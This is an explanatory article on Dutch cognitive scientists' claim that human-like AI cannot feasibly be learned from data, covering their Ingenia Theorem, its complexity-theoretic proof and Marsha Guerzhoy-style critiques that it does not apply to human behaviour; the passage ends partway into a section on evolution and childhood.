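# Dutch academic skepticism of AGI claims and critiques of AI hype

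## Who the Dutch critics are and what they are arguing about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with the breadth of human cognition. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies say they are working towards it, mainly through machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Since 2023 a group of cognitive scientists centred on Radboud University in Nijmegen has argued that machine learning cannot feasibly produce such a system, and has offered a mathematical proof. The group includes Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and Mark Blokpoel. Its members also object to how universities have adopted commercial AI products and to the publicity around those products.

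Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) first released the proof in an August 2023 preprint, *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. The journal version, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), appeared under the same title in *Computational Brain & Behavior* on 27 September 2024. On 27 June 2025, many of the same people led an open letter asking Dutch universities to stop adopting AI uncritically, and a position paper set out the case at length that September. Van Rooij and Guest have since turned to their own discipline with a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI. In Radboud University's report on the article, van Rooij warned researchers against treating AI as a cheat code.

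The Netherlands also has two organisations that expect AGI and fear it. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, and PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Both distrust the AI companies, as the Radboud group does, but they disagree with the group about whether those companies can build AGI.

### The people and their question

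Van Rooij trained as an experimental psychologist at Radboud, took her doctorate in Canada in 2003 and became professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud in July 2021. That autumn she gave an interview to the university's magazine, Vox, titled *New professor Iris van Rooij asks the critical questions of Artificial Intelligence*. She said experimental psychology had disillusioned her early on because it piled up effects without any deep theory, and she compared hoping to get a theory from such a pile to writing a novel by generating random sentences. She said much of AI was about showing what a model could do, while she wanted to know where it got stuck. She also said that nobody explains language by predicting which words a speaker will say next. The interview came a year before the release of ChatGPT, which is built on next-word prediction, so her scepticism is not a reaction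 to the chatbots.

Guest works at the same research institute, the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour, and studies what scientists may infer about a mind from a model that behaves like one. Blokpoel wrote his master's and doctoral theses under van Rooij's supervision, according to van Rooij's curriculum vitae, and then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. He did not co-write the 2024 article, which van Rooij and Guest wrote with Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. Those four add institutions outside Nijmegen, including the University of Amsterdam, the computer science department of Memorial University of Newfoundland and the philosophy department at Bayreuth.

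A psychologist's theory of the mind might be that people make decisions, see, or understand speech by carrying out a certain computation. The common question in this work is whether a brain could finish that computation in the time people actually take.

Van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognition and Intractability*, a textbook on the method, begin with a customer who can order a pizza with any combination of toppings from a list. On one standard account of decision-making, the customer picks the combination with the highest utility, meaning the one they value most. An obvious way to find it is to consider every combination and keep the best. Each topping is either on the pizza or off it, so $n$ toppings give $2^n$ combinations, and 30 toppings already give more than a billion. No customer could consider that many, though the theory may sound harmless when stated in words.

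### What makes a problem intractable

The group draws on complexity theory, a branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the input, $n$. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is exponential if $n$ is in the exponent, as in $2^n$.

On a machine that does a billion steps a second, a procedure that needs $n^2$ steps takes ten microseconds to handle an input of size 100. One that needs $2^n$ steps has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ to do, which takes roughly 40 trillion years, close to 3,000 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 40 billion years. In the same amount of time as the old machine, it could only increase the input size by about ten, since $2^{10}$ is about a thousand.

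Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. This distinction is rough. As van Rooij (2003) concedes in her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition*, an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but useless. She replies that the polynomial algorithms people find in practice usually have small exponents, and that for her purposes it is enough if the exponential ones are all impractical. A large advantage of the distinction is that it hardly depends on the machine. Computer scientists widely accept that any two reasonable kinds of computer, neural networks included, differ in speed by at most a polynomial factor. If so, switching from one kind to another cannot make an exponential problem polynomial, and a psychologist can apply the test without knowing what kind of computer the brain is.

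A slow algorithm does not prove that a problem is hard, because a better algorithm may exist. Van Rooij and colleagues show this in the textbook by changing the pizza problem. If each topping has a fixed value, whatever else is on the pizza, the customer can go down the list once, keep everything with a positive value and stop after $n$ steps. But they then get both pineapple and olives, which they like separately but cannot stand together. More realistically, pairs of toppings can add to or take away from each other's value, and the problem then becomes what computer scientists call NP-hard.

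NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is "Is there a pizza worth at least 50 points to this customer?" Given a particular pizza, a computer can add up the values of its toppings and topping pairs and see whether the total reaches 50. Finding such a pizza may be much harder than checking one. P, which lies inside NP, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

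A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Stephen Cook proved the first NP-hardness result in 1971. Since then, researchers have mostly used reduction, showing that a fast method for a new problem could be used to quickly solve one already known to be hard. By 2003, when van Rooij wrote her dissertation, they had hundreds of examples. The Radboud group also used reduction to prove its theorem about AI.

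Any NP-hardness result has two qualifications that will matter for that theorem. It is conditional on P ≠ NP, which few people doubt. More important, it concerns the worst case. An algorithm counts as polynomial only if it is fast on every possible input, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most inputs that come up in practice are easy. A restricted version of an NP-hard problem can also be easy on every input, as with the customer whose toppings never interact.

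### The tractable cognition thesis

Van Rooij's dissertation turned these ideas into a test for psychology. Earlier theorists had often accepted a theory if a computer could calculate what it described, given unlimited time. She argued that this standard is too permissive, because brains are physical systems with limited time. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) defines the thesis as the claim that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities. A theory in which people routinely solve an intractable problem must therefore be wrong somewhere.

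How strict the test is depends on what counts as tractable. In 2001 the philosopher Marcello Frixione proposed that all cognitive functions are computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij thought that too strict. For some problems, computing time grows exponentially only with one feature of the input, and that feature may stay small in ordinary life. If only five of the 100 toppings on a menu interact with any other, a customer can try all 32 combinations of those five and judge the remaining 95 one at a time. This is quick, although the general problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij's version of the thesis requires only fixed-parameter tractability, which allows this limited kind of exponential growth. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a later survey chapter, lists several cases in which Frixione's version fails and hers survives. AI researchers also took an interest in the thesis, including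 Besold and Robere (2013) in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2003 van Rooij described three ways her colleagues responded when a theory proved computationally intractable. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater wanted to give up logic-based models of everyday reasoning because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. John Tsotsos, who had shown that visual search is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) if the viewer has only the image to go on, kept his model of vision but added the assumption that top-down information narrows the search. Others, such as Paul Thagard, left the theory unchanged and supposed that the brain uses shortcuts. Van Rooij sided with Tsotsos. She wrote that a proof of intractability shows that the theory is too general and that the theorist should look for the constraint that makes the real task feasible. In her view, no single proof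 of this kind can refute a whole framework.

The group draws a much harsher lesson from its proof about AI. People do see and reason, so an intractability result about vision must be a fact about the theory of vision. There is no similar guarantee that engineers can build a mind. Still, a defender of machine learning may ask, as several objections to the theorem do in substance, whether the formal problem in the 2024 article is also too general and some missing constraint makes the engineers' actual task easier.

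Psychologists have proposed several ways the mind might escape intractability: it makes the best use of limited computing power, relies on a toolbox of simple rules adapted to the environment, or consists of many specialised modules. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argued that all three proposals depend on evolution having supplied the right rules or modules, which only moves the difficulty to evolution. A mind that uses shortcuts may run fast, but some process had to find those shortcuts. Three of the paper's four authors, Rich, de Haan and van Rooij, later wrote the article about AGI, in which an engineer takes the place of evolution.

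### From minds to machines

The Radboud group works in a field that rests on computationalism, the view that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, and they grant this view in the 2024 article for the sake of the proof. They think AI companies and many researchers infer from it that we can program cognition into a machine and, at the present rate, soon will. Van Rooij and colleagues accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

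The group uses "AGI" to mean a system with the open-endedness of human cognition, the ability to bring any belief to bear on any new problem. A chess program works in a space fixed by the board, the pieces and a few rules, while a person who plays chess can also work out why the opponent has stormed out of the room, and years later put the scene in a novel. The group takes this ability to be the mark of human cognition and finds it already in single capacities such as language and perception. A system could therefore outplay every human at chess, or do very well on a long list of tests, without being the AGI they say nobody can build. They and the companies may also sometimes be talking about different things, since a firm can call a product AGI because it does economically useful work.

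The article's title also refers to an older grievance. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1983 that the field had two goals: to get computers to do smart things for people and to use computers to find out how people think. For some decades the second goal tied AI closely to psychology. The group says this tie broke around the turn of the century, and that the technology industry now sets the terms on which people discuss AI. As a result, they argue, researchers mistake engineering products for theories of the mind, or even for minds. *Reclaiming AI* means recovering the second goal. The proof about AGI, which takes up the first half of the article, prepares for this argument.

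That proof concerns how hard it is for an engineer with samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves in roughly the same way. After two decades of work on the tractable cognition thesis, it could easily be misread as showing that human thinking is too complex for a computer to run, which the article does not claim. The proof allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time, and according to the article, the result would stand even if all human cognition did. A program that runs quickly can still be hard to find, just as a lock that opens in seconds with the right combination may take years to open without it.

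## The proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues devised a thought experiment in which a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has nearly ideal conditions for building an AI that behaves like a person. She collects examples of what people do in different situations and uses any machine learning method she likes to produce a program from them. According to the Ingenia Theorem, no method can produce such an AI in a feasible amount of time, however good her examples are.

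The proof is a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues formalize the task of learning human-like AI from data as a problem called AI-by-Learning. They show that a fast method for solving it would also yield one for a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard by a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). So there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

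### Dr. Ingenia's advantages

Real engineers mostly train their systems on material from the internet, which has lost much of its context. They often do not know who produced the data or what situation prompted it, and it may be unclear where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. Each of Dr. Ingenia's examples, by contrast, pairs a situation with something people really do in it, without measurement errors or irrelevant details. She can draw as many random examples as she likes, but the time this takes counts towards her total.

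She is given any learning method she wants, including those nobody has invented yet. The theorem concerns only how long the method takes once she has it.

She also knows that what she is looking for exists. Van Rooij and colleagues grant computationalism, which implies that the behaviour in her examples was generated by some program in the heads of the people who supplied them. Many other programs may come close enough to count as human-like.

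Finally, her method is allowed to fail most of the time, and when it works, the program it produces only has to do slightly better than one that picks its behaviour at random.

The proof makes these generous assumptions to set a lower bound on the task's difficulty. If the task is infeasible for Dr. Ingenia, the reasoning goes, it must be at least as hard for engineers who have worse data and want a much better program.

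### AI-by-Learning

To make their definitions exact, van Rooij and colleagues write situations and behaviours as strings of zeros and ones. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. A written question of a hundred characters takes 800 bits at eight bits per character, and there are $2^{800}$ (roughly $10^{241}$) strings of that length. A behaviour $b$ is a string of $m$ bits, and $B$ is the set of all $2^m$ such strings. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines how often each situation comes up and what people do in it. Each sample Dr. Ingenia draws from $\mathcal{D}$ is one pair $(s, b)$.

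Most situations allow several normal responses. A person who hears "Do you know what time it is?" may name the time, look for a clock or just say no, but is unlikely to recite the periodic table. $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in situation $s$. It never includes all of $B$, so some behaviour is always wrong. For simplicity, the article assumes that the number of acceptable behaviours is fixed. A program that picks a behaviour at random is then right with probability $|B_s|/|B|$, the chance level. For example, $m = 9$ gives 512 possible behaviours, and if eight of them are acceptable, the chance level is 8/512, or about 1.6%.

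Dr. Ingenia writes her programs in a language $\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{A}$. Each program $L_A$ describes an algorithm $A$, and $A(s)$ is what the algorithm does in situation $s$. The language may cover only one kind of system, such as neural networks, but it must at least be able to express simple feedforward networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. Van Rooij and colleagues assume only this minimum, although they think human cognition requires more, because people can in principle have infinitely many different thoughts and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation.

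The integer $K$ is the maximum length of the program and can be thought of as the memory Dr. Ingenia has available. She can buy more memory to increase $K$, but she will always have some limit. According to van Rooij and colleagues, engineers who expect machine learning to reach AGI are assuming that their approach keeps working as $K$ grows.

The accuracy of an algorithm, written $\mathrm{acc}(A)$, is how often it does something human-like in a new situation: the probability that $A(s)$ is in $B_s$ when $s$ has length $n$ and comes from $\mathcal{D}$. In the formal problem, the learning method receives $K$ and a sampler for $\mathcal{D}$. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, it must return a program no longer than $K$ whose algorithm $A$ satisfies

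$$\mathrm{acc}(A) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n).$$

The margin $\epsilon(n)$ is how far the accuracy must exceed the chance level. Since the method learns from random examples, it may get an unhelpful batch and return a useless program. The success probability $\delta(n)$ is how often it must avoid this.

Both quantities may shrink as the situation length $n$ grows, but they must stay non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed $d$ they are at least $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough. The functions $1/n$ and $1/n^3$ meet this condition, and at $n = 100$ they equal one in a hundred and one in a million. The function $1/2^n$ does not, and at $n = 100$ it is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which no feasible number of tests could distinguish from zero.

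Suppose that $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are both 1/100. In the example with 512 behaviours, Dr. Ingenia succeeds if one attempt in a hundred gives her a program that acts human-like about 2.6% of the time instead of 1.6%. The program does not have to choose each acceptable behaviour as often as people do. Such a program would not count as AGI, but any AGI would easily meet this standard, so a proof that no feasible method can meet it would also cover AGI.

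### Perfect-vs-Chance

The other problem in the proof is about predicting a single bit. It comes with a size limit $k$ and a way of sampling pairs $(x, y)$, in which $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is either 0 or 1. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect case:** some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ every time.
- **Chance case:** no program of size at most $k$, however slow, predicts $y$ with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

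The task is to determine which case holds. (The article writes $\delta$ for the constant $c$, but this $\delta$ is unrelated to the success probability $\delta(n)$.) With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.1$, the extra term in the chance case is about $10^{-19}$, so every program of the permitted size does essentially no better than a coin flip.

Van Rooij and colleagues admit that this is a "somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. It is hard because, even when a program that predicts perfectly exists, someone still has to find it, and Hirahara showed how to make that program hard to find. The problem looks easy only because perfect prediction and coin-flipping are as far apart as two cases can be.

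His construction starts from a puzzle that can be described using a bank vault. The bank's rule for who can open the vault uses only "and" and "or", such as "the director and either of the two deputies, or all three guards". The puzzle is to decide whether a group of at most a given size, say three people, can open it. This is NP-hard for long rules, and so is even roughly estimating the size of the smallest group.

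Hirahara turns each such rule into a source of examples. He picks a random bit $y$ and splits it into shares, one for each person, so that any group with access to the vault can work out $y$ and any other group learns nothing about it. For the rule "director and deputy", he can give the director a random bit $r$ and give the deputy $r$ if $y$ is 0 or the opposite of $r$ if $y$ is 1. Each share alone looks like a coin flip, but the director and deputy can compare their bits and conclude that $y$ is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

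Hirahara then scrambles the shares. Each person has a long random string $f$ that stays the same across examples. To scramble one bit of that person's share, he draws a new random string $z$ of the same length and counts the positions where both $z$ and $f$ have a one. If the count is odd, he flips the bit. The string $x$ consists of all the scrambled shares and the strings $z$. A program that contains $f$ can repeat the count and undo the scrambling, but the scrambled share looks like noise to a program that contains little information about $f$.

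Random strings cannot be compressed, so a short program can store only a few of them. Suppose each string is a million bits long. If some group of three people can open the vault, a program of a little over three million bits can store their strings, recover their shares and predict $y$ every time. If the smallest such group has thirty people, a program of that length can recover only about three shares, which reveal nothing about $y$, so it predicts $y$ no better than a coin flip. Anyone who can tell the perfect case from the chance case can therefore solve the vault puzzle.

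It is hard to determine whether a sufficiently short program exists. Without the size limit, a program could store everybody's string and predict $y$ in both cases, and Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, quickly finds a program that fits the examples.

His theorem is somewhat stronger than the Ingenia proof requires, because in his chance case even programs larger than the limit by a slowly growing factor do no better than a coin flip. Every instance he proves hard is therefore also an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem answered a question that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised in 1991, when Ko also showed that a large class of standard proof techniques could not be used to answer it.

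### What "intractable" means here

Van Rooij and colleagues explain "intractable" as "formally, NP-hard". Hirahara proves NP-hardness under randomised polynomial-time reductions. Such a reduction uses random choices, such as the long strings in the vault example, to translate an NP problem into a prediction problem, and it works with high probability rather than always. A fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm, with a small probability of error, for every problem in NP.

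The Ingenia Theorem rests on the conjecture that no such algorithms exist. This conjecture is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because it also rules out fast algorithms that make random choices and occasionally make mistakes. Complexity theorists generally believe both, so hardly anyone would reject the theorem because of this assumption.

### The reduction

Suppose, for contradiction, that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The proof runs this method on a Perfect-vs-Chance instance, treating the pairs $(x, y)$ as situations and human behaviours.

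| Part of AI-by-Learning | For Dr. Ingenia | In the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | human behaviour | the sampler in the Perfect-vs-Chance instance |
| Situation | a description of $n$ bits | the string $x$ |
| Possible behaviours | all strings of $m$ bits | 0 and 1 |
| Acceptable behaviours | what people might do | the bit $y$ that comes with $x$ |
| Chance level | depends on the number of acceptable behaviours | 1/2 |
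| Size limit | $K$ | $k$ |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the learner on examples from the sampler and get a program $A$.
2. Draw fresh examples and count how often $A$ predicts the right bit.
3. Repeat these two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect case". Otherwise answer "chance case".

The examples in step 2 have to be fresh because a program could have stored the answers to the ones it learned from.

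For example, take $n = 100$ and let $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ both be 1/100. If the instance is a perfect case, the kind of program the learner is looking for exists, so each run has at least a 1% chance of returning a program with an accuracy of 51% or more. A single run will probably fail, but the chance that 500 independent runs all fail is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

If the instance is a chance case, the program the learner is searching for does not exist. The learner may return nonsense or never stop, so the procedure cuts off any run that exceeds the learner's time limit and discards any program longer than $k$. Every remaining program has an accuracy of at most 50% plus about $10^{-19}$.

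The last step is to tell 51% from 50%. A few hundred test examples are too few for this, since 500 coin tosses often come up 52% heads. With 200,000 examples, the standard deviation of the score is only about 0.11 percentage points, so a cut-off at 50.5% is about 4.5 standard deviations from both 50% and 51%. A coin-flipping program scores above the cut-off about four times in a million, and the chance that at least one of 500 such programs does so is about 0.2%. The procedure therefore gives the right answer more than 99% of the time in either case.

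Testing takes $500 \times 200{,}000 = 100$ million examples, which is feasible, whereas going through all $2^{100}$ strings $x$ is not. More importantly, the number of tests grows slowly with $n$. If $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are $1/n$, the procedure needs about $5n$ runs with $20n^2$ tests each, or roughly $100n^3$ tests in total, and slightly more at large $n$ to keep errors rare. Each test is quick if the candidate programs run in polynomial time. If the learner also runs in polynomial time, which is a premise of the proof, so does the whole procedure.

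But then the procedure is a fast randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, and by Hirahara's theorem no such algorithm exists unless every problem in NP can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm. So the learner cannot exist, and AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result called the Ingenia Theorem.

The very low bar for Dr. Ingenia depends on how small a margin above 50% Hirahara's result allows in the chance case. He writes that most earlier hardness results of this type left a fixed margin. If programs in the chance case could reach 51%, a learner that managed only 50.1% in the perfect case would not help tell the cases apart. Hirahara's margin shrinks so quickly that any non-negligible $\epsilon(n)$ eventually exceeds it, and repeated testing can detect the difference.

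The proof also uses nothing about the learner except the programs it returns. The learner could train a neural network, breed programs by artificial evolution or use some method not yet invented, which is why van Rooij and colleagues can say that the theorem covers all future methods. However, the examples in the reduction come from a source like Hirahara's scrambled shares, not from people. The contradiction arises only if the learner must handle any such source, and Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that nobody has shown human behaviour to be that hard to learn.

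### What the group concludes about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice when $n$ is small, but they describe such situations as trivially simple. They argue that the time and number of examples needed become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. They also call Dr. Ingenia's problem a gross underestimate of the real difficulty, because real engineers have much messier data than she does and aim for far more than a slight edge over chance.

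They first apply this to the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say that building a human-like AI amounts to searching for it in some space of possibilities. Anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice claims to have a procedure that will find such a system, if one exists, in a realistic amount of time. That person would have to prove both that such a procedure can exist and that they have it. According to the Ingenia Theorem, nobody can do this, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the claim that AI is on a fast track to inevitable human-like systems is a logical contradiction.

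Van Rooij and colleagues also argue against the hope that engineers might create human-like AI by luck, even if it is not inevitable. Each system that companies actually produce comes either from a procedure that finishes in a feasible amount of time or from a longer one that somebody has cut short. Neither solves an intractable problem, so the researchers infer that the resulting systems miss even Dr. Ingenia's low bar. They think the errors cannot be kept small and that a system will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much it improves on its predecessors. They therefore call current systems decoys.

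Another suggestion is to build separate systems for language, vision and planning, and connect them afterwards. The first of the group's two replies is that a single capacity such as language is already open-ended, so a system for language alone runs into the same intractability as a system for everything.

In their other reply, they grant that engineers could feasibly learn the parts. If engineers could also feasibly assemble the parts, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem rules out, so the assembly would have to be intractable. This argument shows only that, if the theorem applies to human cognition, at least one of the two stages must be intractable. It does not identify what would go wrong when engineers connect the parts.

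The group also considers it astronomically unlikely that any system engineers build in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", will be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind. The theorem itself concerns only how fast the required resources grow with $n$, so this forecast depends on the further assumption that situations of human-level complexity are already large enough to make those resources unattainable.

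## Whether the proof applies to human behaviour

In the Ingenia Theorem, the learner must handle any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. People are one such source if computationalism is true and their brains compute fast enough. Guerzhoy, who works at the University of Toronto, argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved a result about the whole class of sources and then drew conclusions about people in particular. He released his critique in 2024. In a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he cites it as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, with "intractable" replacing "impossible" in the title.

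### Two meanings of one symbol

Guerzhoy objects that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, $\mathcal{D}$ stands for what people do in different situations, but in the proof it stands for whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance instance. The appendix requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution", and the only restriction is that a fast program must be able to generate samples from it.

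Many distributions meet this condition without resembling anything people do. In some, speakers constantly produce ungrammatical strings. In others, the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people look at contain objects made of parts. A learner that relies on this structure could succeed on human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's scrambled shares, where the reduction needs it to succeed.

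Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if $\mathcal{D}$ is arbitrary. In that case, he says, AI-by-Learning has the wrong name, because it is the general problem of learning a quickly computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these functions cannot feasibly be learned.

A hardness result carries over from a special case to the general problem, but not the other way round. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem in Cook's 1971 proof. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if each condition involves at most two variables, a version known as 2-SAT.

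Suppose the conditions are "Ann or Bob comes to dinner", "Ann stays away or Carol comes" and "Bob stays away or Carol comes". If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, and then so does Carol. Each decision forces the next, so a computer only has to follow the chain and see whether it runs into a contradiction. If a condition mentions three people, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices can multiply. Someone who knows only that SAT is NP-hard therefore cannot say whether a particular list of conditions is hard, because each condition might mention only two people, as in 2-SAT. Guerzhoy argues that the Ingenia Theorem likewise does not settle whether human behaviour is hard to learn.

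This also affects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. Her perfect data make her task easier than theirs, but the task is also harder because her method must handle sources that no engineer will meet. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues did not prove that her task is easier overall, so the result is not a real bound.

### The brightness of a photograph

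Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the situations become pictures and the acceptable behaviours become their correct labels. No step of the proof depends on what $\mathcal{D}$ describes, so the same argument would show that learning to label ImageNet pictures is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal definitions do not capture intractability, or the proof is flawed, or engineers managed an intractable task.

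Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be feasible for small $n$, but $n$ is large for photographs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size the 2012 network used, takes about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per colour value, compared with 800 bits for the hundred-character question in the earlier example.

ImageNet could still conceivably be an intractable problem on which the engineers got lucky. To rule this out, Guerzhoy also considers a much simpler task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The number of examples a learner needs for this is easy to calculate.

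Suppose the learner knows that the label depends on average brightness but does not know the cut-off. It looks at $m$ random labelled images and sets its own cut-off at the brightest one with the label "dark". It can then be wrong only about dark images brighter than that one. Consider the band of dark images just below the true cut-off that makes up 1% of all images. If at least one of the examples falls in this band, the learner's error is at most 1%. Each example misses the band with probability 0.99, so the probability that all of them miss it is

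$$0.99^m \le e^{-0.01m} \le 0.01 \quad \text{if} \quad m \ge \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{0.01} \approx 460.$$

About 460 examples therefore give an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. Larger pictures take longer to average but do not require more examples. Dr. Ingenia only had to beat chance by one percentage point in one attempt out of a hundred, and the theorem was supposed to rule out even that.

The theorem is compatible with this calculation, since a problem can be hard in general and easy for one kind of source. But anyone who defends the theorem by calling the brightness rule an easy special case needs a separate reason to think that human behaviour is not one too.

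### What the Radboud group could reply

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply. The closest thing to a defence is a point that Guerzhoy finds in their article and in a post by van Rooij on X, that the proof uses only distributions that a fast program can sample, rather than completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows far too much, including the hash functions and the ungrammatical speakers. He adds that a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in some interesting sense would be highly interesting, but that the article does not contain one.

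The group has a better reason to consider more than one distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ were fixed, the formal problem would be trivial. Computationalism implies that some program generates the behaviour, so a learner that ignored the examples and printed this program would succeed at once. Nobody knows what the program is, but a problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. The formal problem must therefore cover many distributions to capture the difficulty of finding the program.

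The article allows the behaviour to come from a single individual or from any finite group of people, which suggests that $\mathcal{D}$ could range over all possible people and groups. This would be a much better model of an engineer who does not know in advance how people work. However, the reduction would then work only if the behaviours of possible people included sources as hard as Hirahara's, which nobody has shown.

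### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not say whether the proof can be repaired, but he describes several barriers. The first is that someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely. Without a mathematical description of $\mathcal{D}$, nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning from it, although Guerzhoy thinks it might be possible to check this empirically.

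The existing definition causes problems even in simple cases. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are typed replies. People sometimes answer "I don't know", so a program that always gives this answer will often do something a person might do, while a random string of bits almost never will. If "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to one question in ten, the program beats chance by nearly ten percentage points without having learned anything, however long the questions are.

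If the examples come from real people, a one-line program may therefore meet the theorem's very low standard. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise the standard, for example by requiring the program to give each reply about as often as people do, or to keep up a long conversation. They would then have to show that the higher standard is hard to meet when the examples come from people.

Another barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but some can be much better on a particular problem. The 2012 ImageNet network was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it can use what it learned about a pattern in one corner to detect that pattern in another. This suits photographs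 because objects can appear anywhere in them. The learner in the brightness example had an even stronger bias because the feature that mattered was built in before it received any examples.

Guerzhoy says that inductive bias is not directly a problem for the published proof, because the theorem covers all learners and no bias can help a learner with every source. But if the source is human behaviour, a learner needs only a bias that suits people. Guerzhoy acknowledges that people may never find one good enough for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they won't.

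The group could also try to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes computations whose results are extremely hard to predict from examples. A person given the secret strings and enough time could even work through Hirahara's scrambled shares.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. They could write down the intermediate steps, but learning may become much easier if the learner sees these notes, and the task may become unnatural if the learner does not. His example is a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Neither a learner nor another person can predict the encrypted message without the key,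 so failing at this does not make a machine less human-like.

He adds that most of the algorithms people carry out may be known ones or close to them. An algorithm is much easier to learn when its code is in the training data than when the learner has to work it out from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy admits that no existing code generates human-like behaviour in general. Still, anyone who wants to repair the proof in this way has to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting in its own right, because picking out the unpredictable cases and calling them human behaviour would bias the test.

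It would also have to be a large part. AI-by-Learning measures accuracy over all situations in $\mathcal{D}$, so a program can fail every decryption task and still do well if such tasks make up one situation in a million.

Guerzhoy does not claim AGI is feasible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable, and says he has not proved human behaviour learnable either. In his 2026 paper, he credits them with making their argument precise enough for others to find its flaw. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, this will probably happen before anyone proves such a system possible.

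### Evolution and childhood

Physical processes have already produced human minds. Evolution made brains that can learn to speak and reason, and children learn to do both within a few years. If creating a human-like mind is intractable, it is hard to see how evolution or childhood learning succeeded.

Exhaustive search cannot be the explanation. Earth has roughly $10^{50}$ atoms and is about $10^{17}$ seconds old. If every atom had tried a trillion possibilities a second since the planet formed, they would have tried about $10^{79}$. There are about $10^{241}$ strings of 800 bits, and a description of a brain would be far longer than 800 bits.

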